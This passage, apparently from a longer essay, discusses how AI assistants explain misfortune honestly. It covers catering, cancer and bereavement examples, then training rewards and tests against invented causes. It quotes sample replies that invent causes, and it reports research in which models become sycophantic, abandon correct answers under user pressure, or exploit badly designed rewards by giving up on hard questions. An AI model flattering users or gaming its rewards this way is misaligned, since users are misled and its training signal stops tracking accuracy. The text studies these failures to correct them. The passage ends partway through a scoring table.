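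The third step is hard because the causes of a single case don't divide into shares. The assistant can still say how predictable the event was and how much the known factors raised the odds. For example, evidence can support the claim "Most people with your history never get this." OpenAI tells its models not to put percentages on their own uncertainty unless someone asks. A base rate is different because it is a fact about other people. One parent might take "rare" to mean one in a hundred and another might take it to mean one in a million, so the number matters to parents deciding whether to have another child. Someone who heard his diagnosis an hour ago may not want any numbers yet.

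The fourth step applies only if there was a decision, and sometimes the assistant should skip it even then. A woman whose husband died in a car crash may not have thought of blaming herself for letting him drive, and telling her not to may give her the idea. After a miscarriage, guilt is so common that the reassurance is usually worth that risk.

The last step matters because assistants are likely to invent a cause at the end of an answer. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested would often have done better to stop a sentence earlier, after describing the student's day. Assistants also tend to end with an offer to say more. OpenAI changed one of its models in March 2026 to use fewer teasers such as "If you want…". An offer is still useful if it is specific and the person is likely to want it.

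### The catering firm

Suppose the caterer writes that she ran her firm for three years, and describes the merger in March and the eleven weeks that followed. She asks why her business failed. An assistant that invents a cause might reply:

> It sounds like you grew faster than your systems could handle. When that happens, standards slip and big clients start to look elsewhere. Next time, you could build a solid foundation before you scale.

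This sounds like experienced advice, but she never mentioned growth or slipping standards, and she has already said that the client left because of a merger. A non-answer might be:

> I'm so sorry. Businesses fail for many reasons, and it's impossible to know for certain. I hope you won't be too hard on yourself. Many successful founders failed the first time.

Each sentence is more or less true, but the assistant could have sent the same reply to anyone whose business had failed. A better reply would be:

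> I'm sorry. That's a hard way to lose something you spent three years on. From what you've told me, the firm closed because it needed that one client and had about eleven weeks of cash when they left. The merger was bad luck, and I don't see how you could have predicted it. Depending on one client was a risk you could have seen, but turning down a big contract is a risk too. Whether it was a bad decision depends on what other work you could have got at the time. I can't tell whether your events were making money. If they weren't, the firm was in trouble even without the merger. You could check by subtracting the cost of food, staff and travel from what you charged for your last ten events. If you send me the figures, I'll go through them with you.

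The reply doesn't give a base rate because she didn't ask how common her situation is. If she asks, the assistant could say that roughly half of new businesses in the United States close within five years. That might stop her from thinking she failed at something nearly everyone else manages.

Suppose she isn't satisfied. She writes that businesses don't just fail, and that she wants the assistant to be honest about what she did wrong. This is a request for a mistake, and the assistant doesn't know of one. If it gives in and says that she should have spent more on marketing, it has invented a cause because she asked twice. If it repeats that the merger was bad luck, she may think it is being polite. It could reply:

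> The firm failed because it couldn't survive without that client, and the client left. Nothing you've told me looks like a clear mistake, and I'd be guessing if I named one. If there was one, I'd look for it in your prices or in other regular work you turned down. Was either a problem?

The assistant has told her where a mistake might be without claiming that she made one. She might then remember that in January she turned down a contract to cook school lunches because the big client kept her too busy. This is new evidence, so the assistant should change its answer. It can say that the school contract might have kept the firm open, but that putting a large, reliable client first was probably sensible in January. If she had already read about the merger in the newspaper by then, turning the school down was a worse decision.

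### The cancer diagnosis

The 44-year-old man writes that he has just found out that he has bowel cancer. He doesn't smoke and he runs twice a week. His divorce came through last year, and he asks why this happened to him. An invented cause is easy to find here:

> Divorce is one of the most stressful things a person can go through, and long-term stress weakens the immune system. Your body may have been under more strain than you realized. Giving yourself time to heal emotionally will be an important part of your recovery.

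This reply would be worse than the false advice to the caterer, because it gives him a reason to blame his former wife and suggests that his recovery depends on his feelings. A more cautious assistant might write:

> I'm really sorry to hear this. No one can say why one person gets cancer and another doesn't. Your medical team is best placed to answer your questions.

He may well have asked his medical team already. This would be better:

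> I'm sorry. That's frightening news to get at 44. Bowel cancer starts when cells in the lining of the bowel make errors in copying their DNA. Everyone's cells make these errors, and usually they do no harm. Sometimes several of them affect the genes that control growth, and a tumour slowly forms. Some things raise the risk, but you haven't mentioned one that would explain this. Often nobody can say why one person got it and someone who lived in much the same way didn't. Has anyone in your family had bowel or womb cancer, especially before they were 50? You could also ask whether the hospital has tested your tumour for signs of Lynch syndrome, which runs in families. The result can affect your treatment and the check-ups your relatives need.

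The reply doesn't mention the divorce, because he hasn't said he blames it. The assistant calls the cancer partly unexplained, then asks the question most likely to help explain it. If he answers that his mother and her brother both had bowel cancer in their forties, the assistant should revise its first answer and say that an inherited cause now looks much more likely and that he should tell his doctors this week.

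But he might instead write back that there has to be a reason and that he knows it was the divorce. The assistant could say:

> I can see why you'd connect them, when one came so soon after the other. I don't think the divorce caused this, though. Studies haven't shown that stress causes bowel cancer, and these tumours usually take years to grow, so yours had probably started before last year. What has it been like since you found out?

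The question at the end lets him talk about the divorce without having to argue that it made him ill. If he says again that the divorce caused it, a third explanation would probably do little good. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the assistant restates the scientific consensus and adds that it isn't there to persuade anyone. That tone would be too breezy for a man with cancer, but the assistant can likewise disagree once and then move on. It should return to the subject if he starts to act on the belief, such as by planning to tell his children that their mother gave him cancer.

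### When a false cause would be a comfort

Some people would be happier with a false explanation, at least for a while. Suppose a man of 90 in a hospice asks why his brother drowned in 1949, and whether it could have been his brother's heart. They were teenagers, and he had dared his brother to swim out to a buoy. Nobody can check any more, none of his decisions depend on the answer, and no one else would be affected. Telling him "Yes, it was almost certainly his heart" might give him a few peaceful weeks.

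Lewis's view that a comforting falsehood has no merit at all seems too strong, because a few peaceful weeks are worth something. But in this case the truth can give most of the same comfort, since the lie differs only in saying that his heart was "almost certainly" the cause. Undetected heart conditions do cause some drownings among healthy young swimmers, so the assistant can honestly say that it could have been his heart and that nobody can know. It can add that teenagers dare each other to do such things all the time and hardly ever expect anyone to die.

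In harder cases, the truth offers less comfort. Perhaps the man's brother had said he was too tired to go, and the man called him a coward until he went. The best argument for honesty here is that lying would affect everyone else who asks. If assistants told kind lies whenever the lies seemed harmless, a woman who hears that nothing she did caused her miscarriage couldn't know whether that was true or just kind. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems right in one conversation can damage trust in all of them. A nurse who lies once to one patient doesn't have this problem to the same extent.

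An assistant's lies would be hard to hide, because it answers millions of people, who compare the answers. A company could keep a policy of lying secret only by deceiving all of its users about it, which weakens the objection that lies damage trust only if people find out about them. A more serious objection is that the old man is left worse off by a rule that exists for other people's benefit. That is true, and an honest assistant will probably leave a few people worse off than a skilful liar would. Honesty still seems better, because many more people need to be able to believe an assistant when it tells them that something wasn't their fault.

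He could also ask the assistant to tell him that it was his heart even if that isn't true. Askell and colleagues don't count it as dishonest for Claude to lie to users who ask it to, since both know the answer may be false. But the answer may not comfort him much, because he would know that too.

### When "chance" sounds like a dismissal or an excuse

Some of the Swedish cancer patients were disappointed to hear only that they had been unlucky. An assistant can avoid some of this disappointment by leaving out "just" and saying what happened by chance, as in "the copying errors happened to affect genes that control growth". It can also admit that the answer isn't very satisfying. It shouldn't claim to know how the person feels, which OpenAI also advises against. Some people will find any such answer cold, and adding a cause won't fix that.

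Blaming chance is a more serious mistake when it excuses someone. Suppose two drivers read text messages at the wheel, and one of them hits and kills a girl who steps into the road. It was chance which driver killed someone (philosophers call this moral luck), but both were driving dangerously. If the girl's father asks why she died, "it was chance" would be a terrible answer. She died because the driver was reading a text. Chance is part of the answer only if he asks why it was his daughter and not another child.

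Often nobody has established yet whether anyone was at fault. A man writes that a hospital sent his wife home with a fever and that she died of sepsis the next day. The assistant has only his short account, so it can't say whether the hospital was negligent. It can explain that early sepsis is easy to mistake for flu, and that hospitals have procedures for spotting it, which staff may or may not have followed. He can ask for her records and an investigation. The assistant should also mention that legal claims have time limits, because he may not think of that for months.

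The company that provides the assistant may want it to blame chance. Suppose the hospital has told its chatbot to describe every complication as unavoidable. Askell and colleagues let businesses restrict what Claude discusses, but not make it give users false information that could deceive them. Claude could therefore decline to discuss the case, but it couldn't tell the widower that his wife's death was unavoidable. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that a developer's explicit instructions can override, although its usage policies may still forbid the hospital from misleading patients. Claude's rule protects the widower better, since he can't see the hospital's instructions.

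### When the person did contribute

A man with lung cancer who smoked a pack a day for thirty years asks whether smoking caused it. The assistant should say "Very probably, yes." A long introduction about how complicated cancer is would only make him think the answer is too awful to say. The assistant can add that most smokers start in their teens and find it very hard to stop, and that stopping now can still help his treatment.

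If a lifelong smoker with lung cancer asks only about the side effects of chemotherapy, the assistant doesn't need to tell him what caused the cancer. Askell and colleagues distinguish a strong duty not to deceive from a weaker duty to volunteer information, which permits this silence. OpenAI's rule is stricter as written, because it treats deliberately withholding information as a lie of omission if the information would materially change what the user believes. But the smoker surely knows that smoking causes lung cancer, so staying silent doesn't mislead him.

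Silence can mislead someone who doesn't know the risk. Suppose a father's baby died while they were asleep together on the sofa, and the doctors found no medical cause. He writes, "So there was nothing we could have done." An assistant that replies only with sympathy will seem to agree. It could instead say:

> I can't tell you that, because sleeping on a sofa with a baby does raise the risk. But most babies who sleep that way wake up, and nobody can know whether yours would have lived if he had been in his cot. You didn't mean to put him in danger.

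This will hurt him. The main reason to say it is that he or his partner may have another baby, or may tell a friend with a newborn that the sofa is fine. If he hasn't raised the question and there is no other baby, the assistant can wait until he asks.

Another objection is that the truth might be dangerous for him, since guilt after a death can come with thoughts of suicide. OpenAI tells its models to respond to signs of serious risk even if the person hasn't mentioned suicide. If the father writes that his family would be better off without him, the assistant should stop discussing the sofa, ask him directly whether he is thinking of killing himself, and help him reach someone who can be with him.

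### Questions within a religion

Some people ask why something happened and expect an answer from their religion. Askell and colleagues consider it honest to answer within a framework if the context makes the framework clear. Their example is tarot. Claude can explain what a card means without discussing whether tarot works, and the user can always ask what Claude thinks of it. In the same way, an assistant can tell a Christian how the Bible treats undeserved suffering. In the Book of Job, friends insist that Job must have done something to deserve his losses, and at the end God tells them that they were wrong. (Job's friends may be the best-known people in literature to have invented a cause.)

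The comparison with tarot isn't perfect. Someone who asks about a card may be only curious, but a mother who asks whether her dead son is with God probably wants to know if it is true. If the assistant simply says yes, it asserts something it has no way of knowing. "Catholics believe that he is" would be accurate, and the mother can take it as an answer if she shares the belief. If she asks what the assistant thinks, it can say that medicine explains how he died but can't settle whether his death had a purpose. The assistant has no evidence for telling her that it had none.

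Working within a user's religion can do harm if the user's explanation is cruel. Suppose a woman asks whether God gave her son leukaemia to punish her for an affair. The assistant can say plainly that an affair can't give a child leukaemia, which is a medical fact whatever her religion. It shouldn't list religious arguments for and against the idea. It can then draw on the religion itself. In the Gospel of John, the disciples ask whether a man was born blind because of his own sin or his parents', and Jesus answers that it was neither. A hospital chaplain could talk to her about this for much longer and with more authority.

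Religious traditions disagree among themselves, so the assistant should not present the most comforting teaching as the only one. In the same passage, Jesus also says that the man was born blind so that God's works could be shown in him, an idea that consoles some parents and horrifies others. The assistant should be much less accommodating if the belief affects treatment. If the woman plans to stop her son's chemotherapy and rely on prayer, it should tell her that he will probably die without the chemotherapy, and that she can pray for him while he continues it.

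### Coincidences that seem like messages

A widow writes that a robin has come to her garden every morning since her husband's funeral, and that she feels it is him. She hasn't asked a question, and the belief does no harm, so the assistant has no reason to correct her. It can ask what she thinks about when she sees the robin. If she asks whether it really is her husband, the assistant can't say yes. It could say that it has no way of knowing, that robins often keep to the same small patch all year, and that many people feel close to someone they have lost in such moments. She may be a little disappointed, but she can go on enjoying the robin.

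Sometimes a belief like this is a sign of illness. OpenAI gives the example of a user who thinks that television newscasters can read their thoughts. In the recommended reply, the assistant says that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences, and asks whether the user has ever had a thought that the newscasters didn't mention. This is a good question because people tend to overlook such cases. But the assistant also tells the user that they seem to have "noticed a strong link", which is a mistake, since nobody has shown that a link exists. "It seems to you that they're connected" would be safer.

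In another version, the user is becoming stressed and asks why the newscasters might be targeting them. Here OpenAI counts the reply about coincidences as flawed, because it ignores the user's distress. The assistant should say that it can't explain why newscasters would single the user out, that people under stress sometimes have experiences like this, and that a clinician or someone they trust could help. This seems right, because a frightened person needs support from other people more than an explanation of probability, and people rarely give up a delusion after hearing a good argument against it.

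Most cases fall somewhere between the robin and the newscasters, so the assistant can look at how the belief affects the person. It should be more worried if the messages give orders or threaten someone, if the person has stopped sleeping, or if they think more and more events are about them. It should also step in if the belief is about to cost the person a lot of money. If the widow decides that the robin wants her to put her savings into lottery tickets with her husband's birthday on them, the assistant should tell her that those numbers are no more likely to win than any others.

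## Training a model to give such answers

A developer can put rules like these in an assistant's instructions, but most of the assistant's habits come from training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. In post-training, the developer scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The usual ways of scoring reward invented causes, and some obvious corrections reward non-answers instead.

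### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They show that pretraining leads to such errors even if every document is accurate. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know one by having read it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear just once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reason a particular catering firm failed probably appears nowhere in the data, but accounts of why other firms failed are easy to find, and nearly all name a cause.

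Post-training could correct this, but most tests of models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined work this way. The tenth gives partial credit for "I don't know", but its scoring guide may still rank that below an answer with made-up facts.

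They propose taking points off for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty is t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

A guess has an expected score above zero only if p, its chance of being right, is greater than t. With t at 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which looks like a slip). A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores an average of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8, so the model does better to admit that it doesn't know.

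The same penalty produces non-answers if a developer applies it carelessly. Suppose an assistant's reply to the caterer makes five statements, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, so the chance that all five are true is only 59%. If one false statement makes the whole reply wrong, the reply scores about −0.64 on average, and "I don't know" scores better. If the grader marks each statement separately, the same reply scores 3 points on average. Counting only errors favours non-answers even more strongly, because a model that always says "I don't know" never makes any.

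Kalai and colleagues mainly discuss single factual questions. They accept that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") leave out hedging, omitting doubtful details and asking the user a question. These make up much of a good reply to the caterer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the same research, adds that some real-world questions can't be answered however capable the model is. Nobody has an answer key for why her firm failed, so developers have to rely on someone's opinion of the reply.

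### What raters reward

In preference training, raters compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. This can exaggerate the raters' preferences. If 60% of them prefer a reply that names a cause, the assistant may learn to name one nearly every time, because that reply always has the higher score.

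*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) summarizes research in which raters often preferred confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), raters also prefer answers that agree with them. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* cites an experiment in which models got much worse at simple arithmetic when the user claimed that 1 + 1 = 956446. Preference training has reduced some errors, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but raters can look those up, unlike the reason the caterer's firm failed.

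Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who couldn't easily check an answer. They gave high-school graduates eight hard problems in maths, physics and chemistry, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. The table shows three of the five groups, each of 25 people.

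| What participants saw | Rated the explanation helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | – | 60% | 54% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 83% | 74% | 58% |
| The answer and arguments on both sides | 72% | 68% | 47% |

"Helpful" here meant that the explanation helped people understand how the AI had reached its answer. People rated the one-sided arguments highest of all the explanations in the study, although a different model had written them afterwards, without any information about how the first had reached its answer.

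The differences in the last column are uncertain because each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers. A gap like the one between 58% and 47% would arise by chance at least one time in eight, and the rise from 54% to 58% could easily be noise. One-sided arguments also made people accept more right answers, so they were not simply misleading. Their high helpfulness rating is still a problem for training, because a developer who rewarded helpfulness would favour the one-sided argument over the two-sided one even if it left people worse at spotting mistakes.

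### Training for warmth

Someone who asks why their child died needs a kind reply, and developers train assistants to sound kind. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether such training makes models less accurate. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and the facts. Then they trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

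They tested the models on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The paper's headline result is that the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. That range presumably comes from particular models and conditions, because the average increase on plainly worded questions was 7.4 points. The average was 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Expressing anger or happiness made no clear difference.

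The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* describes a user who asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina. The original model corrected the user, while the warm one began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that many people believe he did. The warm models did especially badly on messages that combined sadness with a mistaken belief. The widow's message saying that she killed her husband by telling him to rest combines the two in the same way.

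Any retraining might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The effect on these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models' extra errors therefore did not come from the conversations, the training procedure or simply from changing a model's style. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but their error rates still rose by 7 points after adjusting for length.

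The control can't show which part of warmth caused the harm. The warm replies included validating language as well as expressions of empathy, and a model that learns to validate people's feelings may also validate their beliefs. If so, a model might be able to learn kindness without learning to agree. The study also provides little evidence about non-answers, because most of its tests excluded replies in which a model said it couldn't answer. The models date from 2024, so the size of the effect in current assistants is unknown.

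### Rewards for honest confidence

One remedy is to have the model state how confident it is and to reward it for being right about that too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and what happened. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best average score by stating its true probability of being right. Their reward is:

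reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose a model reads a café's accounts and says the café lost money mainly because of its rent, and there is a 60% chance that an accountant would confirm this.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
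| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

If a cause has a 60% chance of being right, the model does best by saying 60%. When the model states its confidence honestly, its average reward is the square of its chance of being right. Naming a cause with a 20% chance would therefore bring an average reward of only 0.04, so the model also does better by naming the most likely cause it can find.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on 20,000 questions that each came with several paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The model answered 63.0% of questions correctly after ordinary right-or-wrong training and 62.1% after training with the new reward. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, was 0.37 after ordinary training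 and 0.03 after the new training. Telling the ordinary model to think about its uncertainty, without retraining it, lowered the error only to 0.34. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after the new training. A model whose confidence is off by an average of 21 points on unfamiliar material could still badly mislead someone who asks about an illness.

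They also checked whether the model's confidence in contradictory answers added up to no more than 100%, and on unfamiliar questions it often added up to more. A developer couldn't apply this check directly to causes, because smoking and traffic fumes may both have been needed for Ted's lung cancer, so each cause needs its own probability. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends this kind of training from a single answer to a distribution over several, but this would suit causes only if the alternatives excluded one another, as "the rent alone" and "the rent and the prices together" do.

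Another variant, *RL-ARC* (2026), has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. This might help with explanations, since a model can correctly say that an illness was mostly chance but still give a false account of how it arose.

In 2025 Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec found that a popular training algorithm makes models overconfident about outcomes that are partly random. The overconfidence came from a step that rescales each reward by how much the rewards vary within a group of answers, and removing that step fixed the problem.

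### How a model can learn to call everything chance

Small changes to the reward can teach a model to give wrong answers. If the reward were the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with this reward, and it got almost every question wrong.

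They also tried doubling the Brier penalty while still giving one point for a right answer. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right then earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. Replying "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0, so the model earns more by giving up on hard questions. On questions with missing paragraphs like those above, its accuracy was 53% on the easiest, compared with 63% after ordinary training, and 10% on the hardest, compared with 21%. On one set of maths problems accuracy hardly changed, and on another it fell to almost zero. With the original penalty, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training.

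Tan and colleagues prove that rewards of this form avoid the problem as long as the Brier penalty has no more weight than the point for a correct answer. The proof covers the model's incentives but not how well it will learn. Another reward, which punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence, also passed their test but cut accuracy on the easier problems in one maths set from 53% to 33%.

Even the safe reward could go wrong for questions about causes. In these experiments "Unknown" counted as a wrong answer, but "it was chance" will often be right. Suppose that 80 of 100 failed firms in the training data failed mostly by chance and the other 20 had a fault that their accounts would reveal. A model that always says "chance" with 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated and earns an average reward of 0.64, but it misses all 20 faults, including that of any caterer whose prices lost money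 on every event.

If the model could ask for the accounts first, and they raised its chance of being right to 95%, it would earn 0.90. A developer would therefore have to train it on whole conversations and score it only after it has been able to ask, because scoring the first reply would give it no reason to ask.

Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without enough information should say so with full confidence or guess with very low confidence. For the caterer, saying so is clearly better, provided the model also says what information is missing.

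All of these experiments used questions with known answers, as did *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), which tried a different reward on trivia and other factual questions. To use such rewards for personal questions, a developer would need cases where the cause is known. The developer could, for example, simulate thousands of small firms, rerun each failure without the merger or with higher prices, and record which change would have saved the firm. The model could then learn from known answers, but it might learn how the simulator works instead of how actual businesses do.

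### Training on written rules

Developers can also train a model on rules like those that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model drafts a reply, criticizes it against a written principle and rewrites it. If the draft told the caterer that her business had grown too fast, the model could point out that she never mentioned growth and leave the claim out of the rewrite. The developer then trains the model to imitate the rewritten replies. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of replies using the principles, and its choices replace human ratings.

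This method optimizes for a grader model's judgment of whether a reply follows the rules, and that judgment may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues warn that grader models sometimes accept a confident wrong answer. The assistant might also learn to use the rules' wording without following them, and put "I can't be certain, but" in front of the same invented cause. The grader would catch this more often if the developer gave it facts that the assistant didn't have, such as the caterer's real accounts.

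In the warmth experiment, GPT-4o had instructions to keep the facts in every reply it rewrote, yet models trained on those replies became less accurate. Training on kind, truthful example answers could also make a model less accurate if the assistant in them hardly ever disagrees with anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest including examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they didn't test either idea. For chance events, the examples could include the man who insists that his divorce caused his cancer and the father who says there was nothing he could have done.

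### Pairs that differ only in the outcome

Baron and Hershey measured outcome bias by describing the same decision once with a good result and once with a bad one. A developer could use pairs like this for training. In one version, the caterer takes on a large client, which later merges with a competitor, and her firm closes. In the other, she has the same information and makes the same choice, but the client does not merge and her firm does well. The model rates her decision from 0 to 10 in each version, and training penalizes the squared difference between the ratings. If the model gives her 8 when the firm does well and 4 when it closes, the penalty is 16.

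One flaw in this proposal is that a model can avoid the penalty by rating every decision a 5, or by writing that all business decisions involve risk. The training set therefore also needs pairs in which the outcome is the same but the decision is different, and training should penalize the model for giving both decisions the same rating. For example, the caterer could charge enough to cover her costs in one version and lose money on every event in the other.

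The outcome is also sometimes good evidence about the decision. If half of all footbridge designs are bad, a collapse at the rates given earlier raises the probability of bad design from 50% to 97%. A model that had learned to ignore outcomes would miss this. The pairs should therefore state everything the decision-maker knew and how good the decision was given that information, so that the outcome provides no further evidence about the decision. Other examples should leave those details out, and in those the model should change its judgement as much as the outcome justifies.

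### Scoring false causes and missing information together

A reward could also penalize invented causes and non-answers at the same time. For each training case, experts would write down what the user has said, which causes the evidence supports and what a useful reply should contain. A grader would then split the model's reply into separate claims and compare them with this list. A simple version of the score is:

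score = useful points made − 3 × unsupported causes

The 3 matches the penalty for a confidence threshold of 75%. The replies to the caterer in the previous section show how the scoring would work. The first reply gave two unsupported causes, that she had outgrown her systems and that her standards had slipped, so it scores −6. The non-answer scores 0. The better reply scores 4, with one point each for explaining her dependence on one client, saying that she couldn't have predicted the merger, acknowledging that her profits were unknown and telling her how to check them. If useful points earned no credit, the last two replies would tie at 0. Without the penalty, a model could name twenty possible causes and collect a point for each one that happened to be on the list.

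The grader would have to treat "It was bad luck" as a claim about the cause and penalize it like any other wrong claim if the case file contained a fault that the model could have found. Otherwise the model could avoid the penalty by blaming luck. The grader would also need to count hedged causes, as Zhu and colleagues did, or the model would learn to add "may" to every cause it named.

Nobody knows how well such a reward would work on personal questions, and much would depend on the grader. In about a quarter of cases, Zhu and colleagues' two human scorers disagreed on whether an explanation overreached at all. If a grader catches only crude inventions, training will make the model's inventions more plausible. Experts could reduce this risk by regularly checking a sample of the highest-scoring replies and adding the mistakes they find to the training cases.

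Giving a point for every useful fact also encourages long answers. A mother whose baby has just died might get the mechanism, the base rate, the risk factors and the chance of it happening again, when she only wanted to know whether he had been in pain. The experts could list only what she needs at that point in the conversation and take points off for the rest. They would have to guess what that is, and different mothers would want different things.

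## Testing a model's answers about chance

Developers still have to check an assistant's answers after training it to give better ones, and with real users the true cause is usually unknown. A grader can see that the caterer never mentioned growing too fast, but might give full marks to an invented cause that fits her story.

Scoring can go wrong even when somebody knows the cause. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tested models on reports of real failures in cloud computing. In one case, a configuration change in a load balancer had broken file uploads, but a model's answer gave the cause as a generic fault in a "backend service, API, or database". The answer still scored highly because the scoring compared its wording with the correct report, and both mentioned users and file uploads.

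A tester can avoid the problem by writing cases whose causes are known. The designs proposed below borrow from published studies, but nobody has tried them together.

### Simulated cases

A tester could use simulated firms like those suggested for training. When a catering firm closes in the simulator, the tester reruns it 100 times with the same decisions and new random events, such as mergers. If it closes in only 10 of the reruns, the failure was mostly bad luck. If it closes in 95, but in only 20 when the tester raises just the prices, low prices were probably the cause. *NoisyCausal* (2026) describes a way to turn cases like these into text. The steps are to draw a network of causes, label them with things from medicine, education or economics, add misleading noise and write a question.

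Some test cases should contain nothing to find. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four AI agents simulated investment returns and asked whether they could forecast them better than the past average would. In 110 of the samples, no forecast could beat that average. The agents said they had found one that did in 16% to 44% of these samples, while an ordinary statistical test gave a false alarm in 8%. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) attributes most such mistakes to agents misunderstanding statistical significance, or trying several analyses and believing the most striking one. An assistant does much the same when it searches a user's story for the most suspicious detail.

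The random events must be unpredictable from what the assistant sees. In an earlier version of the experiment, Liu drew them from a limited pool, and some of the agents' forecasting models used the repeats to predict the next return.

Testers who prefer real cases have a different problem, because people usually write up such cases after they know the outcome. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared the case texts used in medical tests with what staff had recorded when the patient arrived. Models named the right diagnosis 13 to 19 percentage points more often from the case texts. This difference is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, since the case texts may also contain more information for other reasons. A tester can avoid the problem by having someone write the caterer's story before the simulator determines whether her firm survives.

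### Pairs of cases

If every case were due to chance, an assistant could get a perfect score by always saying so. The test therefore needs cases with a findable cause, and these should look as much like the others as possible. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes unsolvable puzzles by deleting a single example from solvable ones. Similarly, a tester could pair the caterer's message with two sets of accounts, one in which her last ten events made a profit and one in which they all lost money. The assistant should get the accounts only if it asks for them.

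The pairs suggested for training, in which the caterer makes the same decision but the outcome differs, can also serve as a test. A fresh copy of the assistant rates her decision to take on the large client in each version, and the tester repeats this with a reckless decision. Suppose the average ratings out of 10 are:

| | Firm did well | Firm closed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decision | 8 | 6 |
| Reckless decision | 5 | 3 |

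The outcome changes the ratings by 2 points and the quality of the decision changes them by 3. If the message contains everything she knew at the time, the outcome should hardly change them.

Users rarely ask for ratings, so the tester should also look at ordinary replies. If the assistant calls her dependence on one client a mistake when the firm closes and doesn't mention it when the firm does well, it is probably judging by the outcome. (Some difference is reasonable, since someone whose firm is doing well may not have asked about mistakes.)

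### When the simulated user disagrees

The test should continue after the first reply. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made models change 4% to 11% of their answers, and a false counterclaim made them change 15% to 34%.

Models do worse in longer arguments. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user who is wrong, never gives in and makes a new argument at every turn. The table shows how often other models ended up asserting the user's false belief as fact.

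| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures include a few questions that each model got wrong from the start, and Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the first column is probably the better guide. The models mostly had the right answer. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it often still contained the correct position when the model gave in.

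Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic, weakening the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them. That is worrying for questions about chance, because a widow who says she killed her husband will sound emotional without trying to sway the model.

The strict definition of giving in would miss some mistakes that matter here. If the man with bowel cancer insists, and the assistant says his divorce may have played some part, it hasn't asserted his belief as fact. But Tang and colleagues also score each reply from 0 to 4 for how firmly the assistant holds to the correct position, and this reply would lose marks.

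An assistant that never changes its answer would do well in SPINE, so a tester should add conversations in which the user is right. For example, if the caterer mentions at the third turn that she had read about the merger before turning down the school contract, the assistant should change its answer.

### Scoring three assistants

The scoring rule can decide which assistant looks best. Suppose a test has 50 pairs of failed firms, and in each pair one firm had a findable fault and the other failed by chance.

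- The first assistant always names a cause. It finds the real fault in 30 of the 50 faulty firms, names the wrong one in the other 20, and invents a cause for all 50 unlucky firms.
- The second always says "it was chance".
- The third tries to tell the cases apart. Among the faulty firms it finds 35 faults, names 5 wrong ones and says "chance" 10 times. Among the unlucky firms it says "chance" 42 times and invents 8 causes.

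| Scoring rule | Always names a cause | Always says "chance" | Tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
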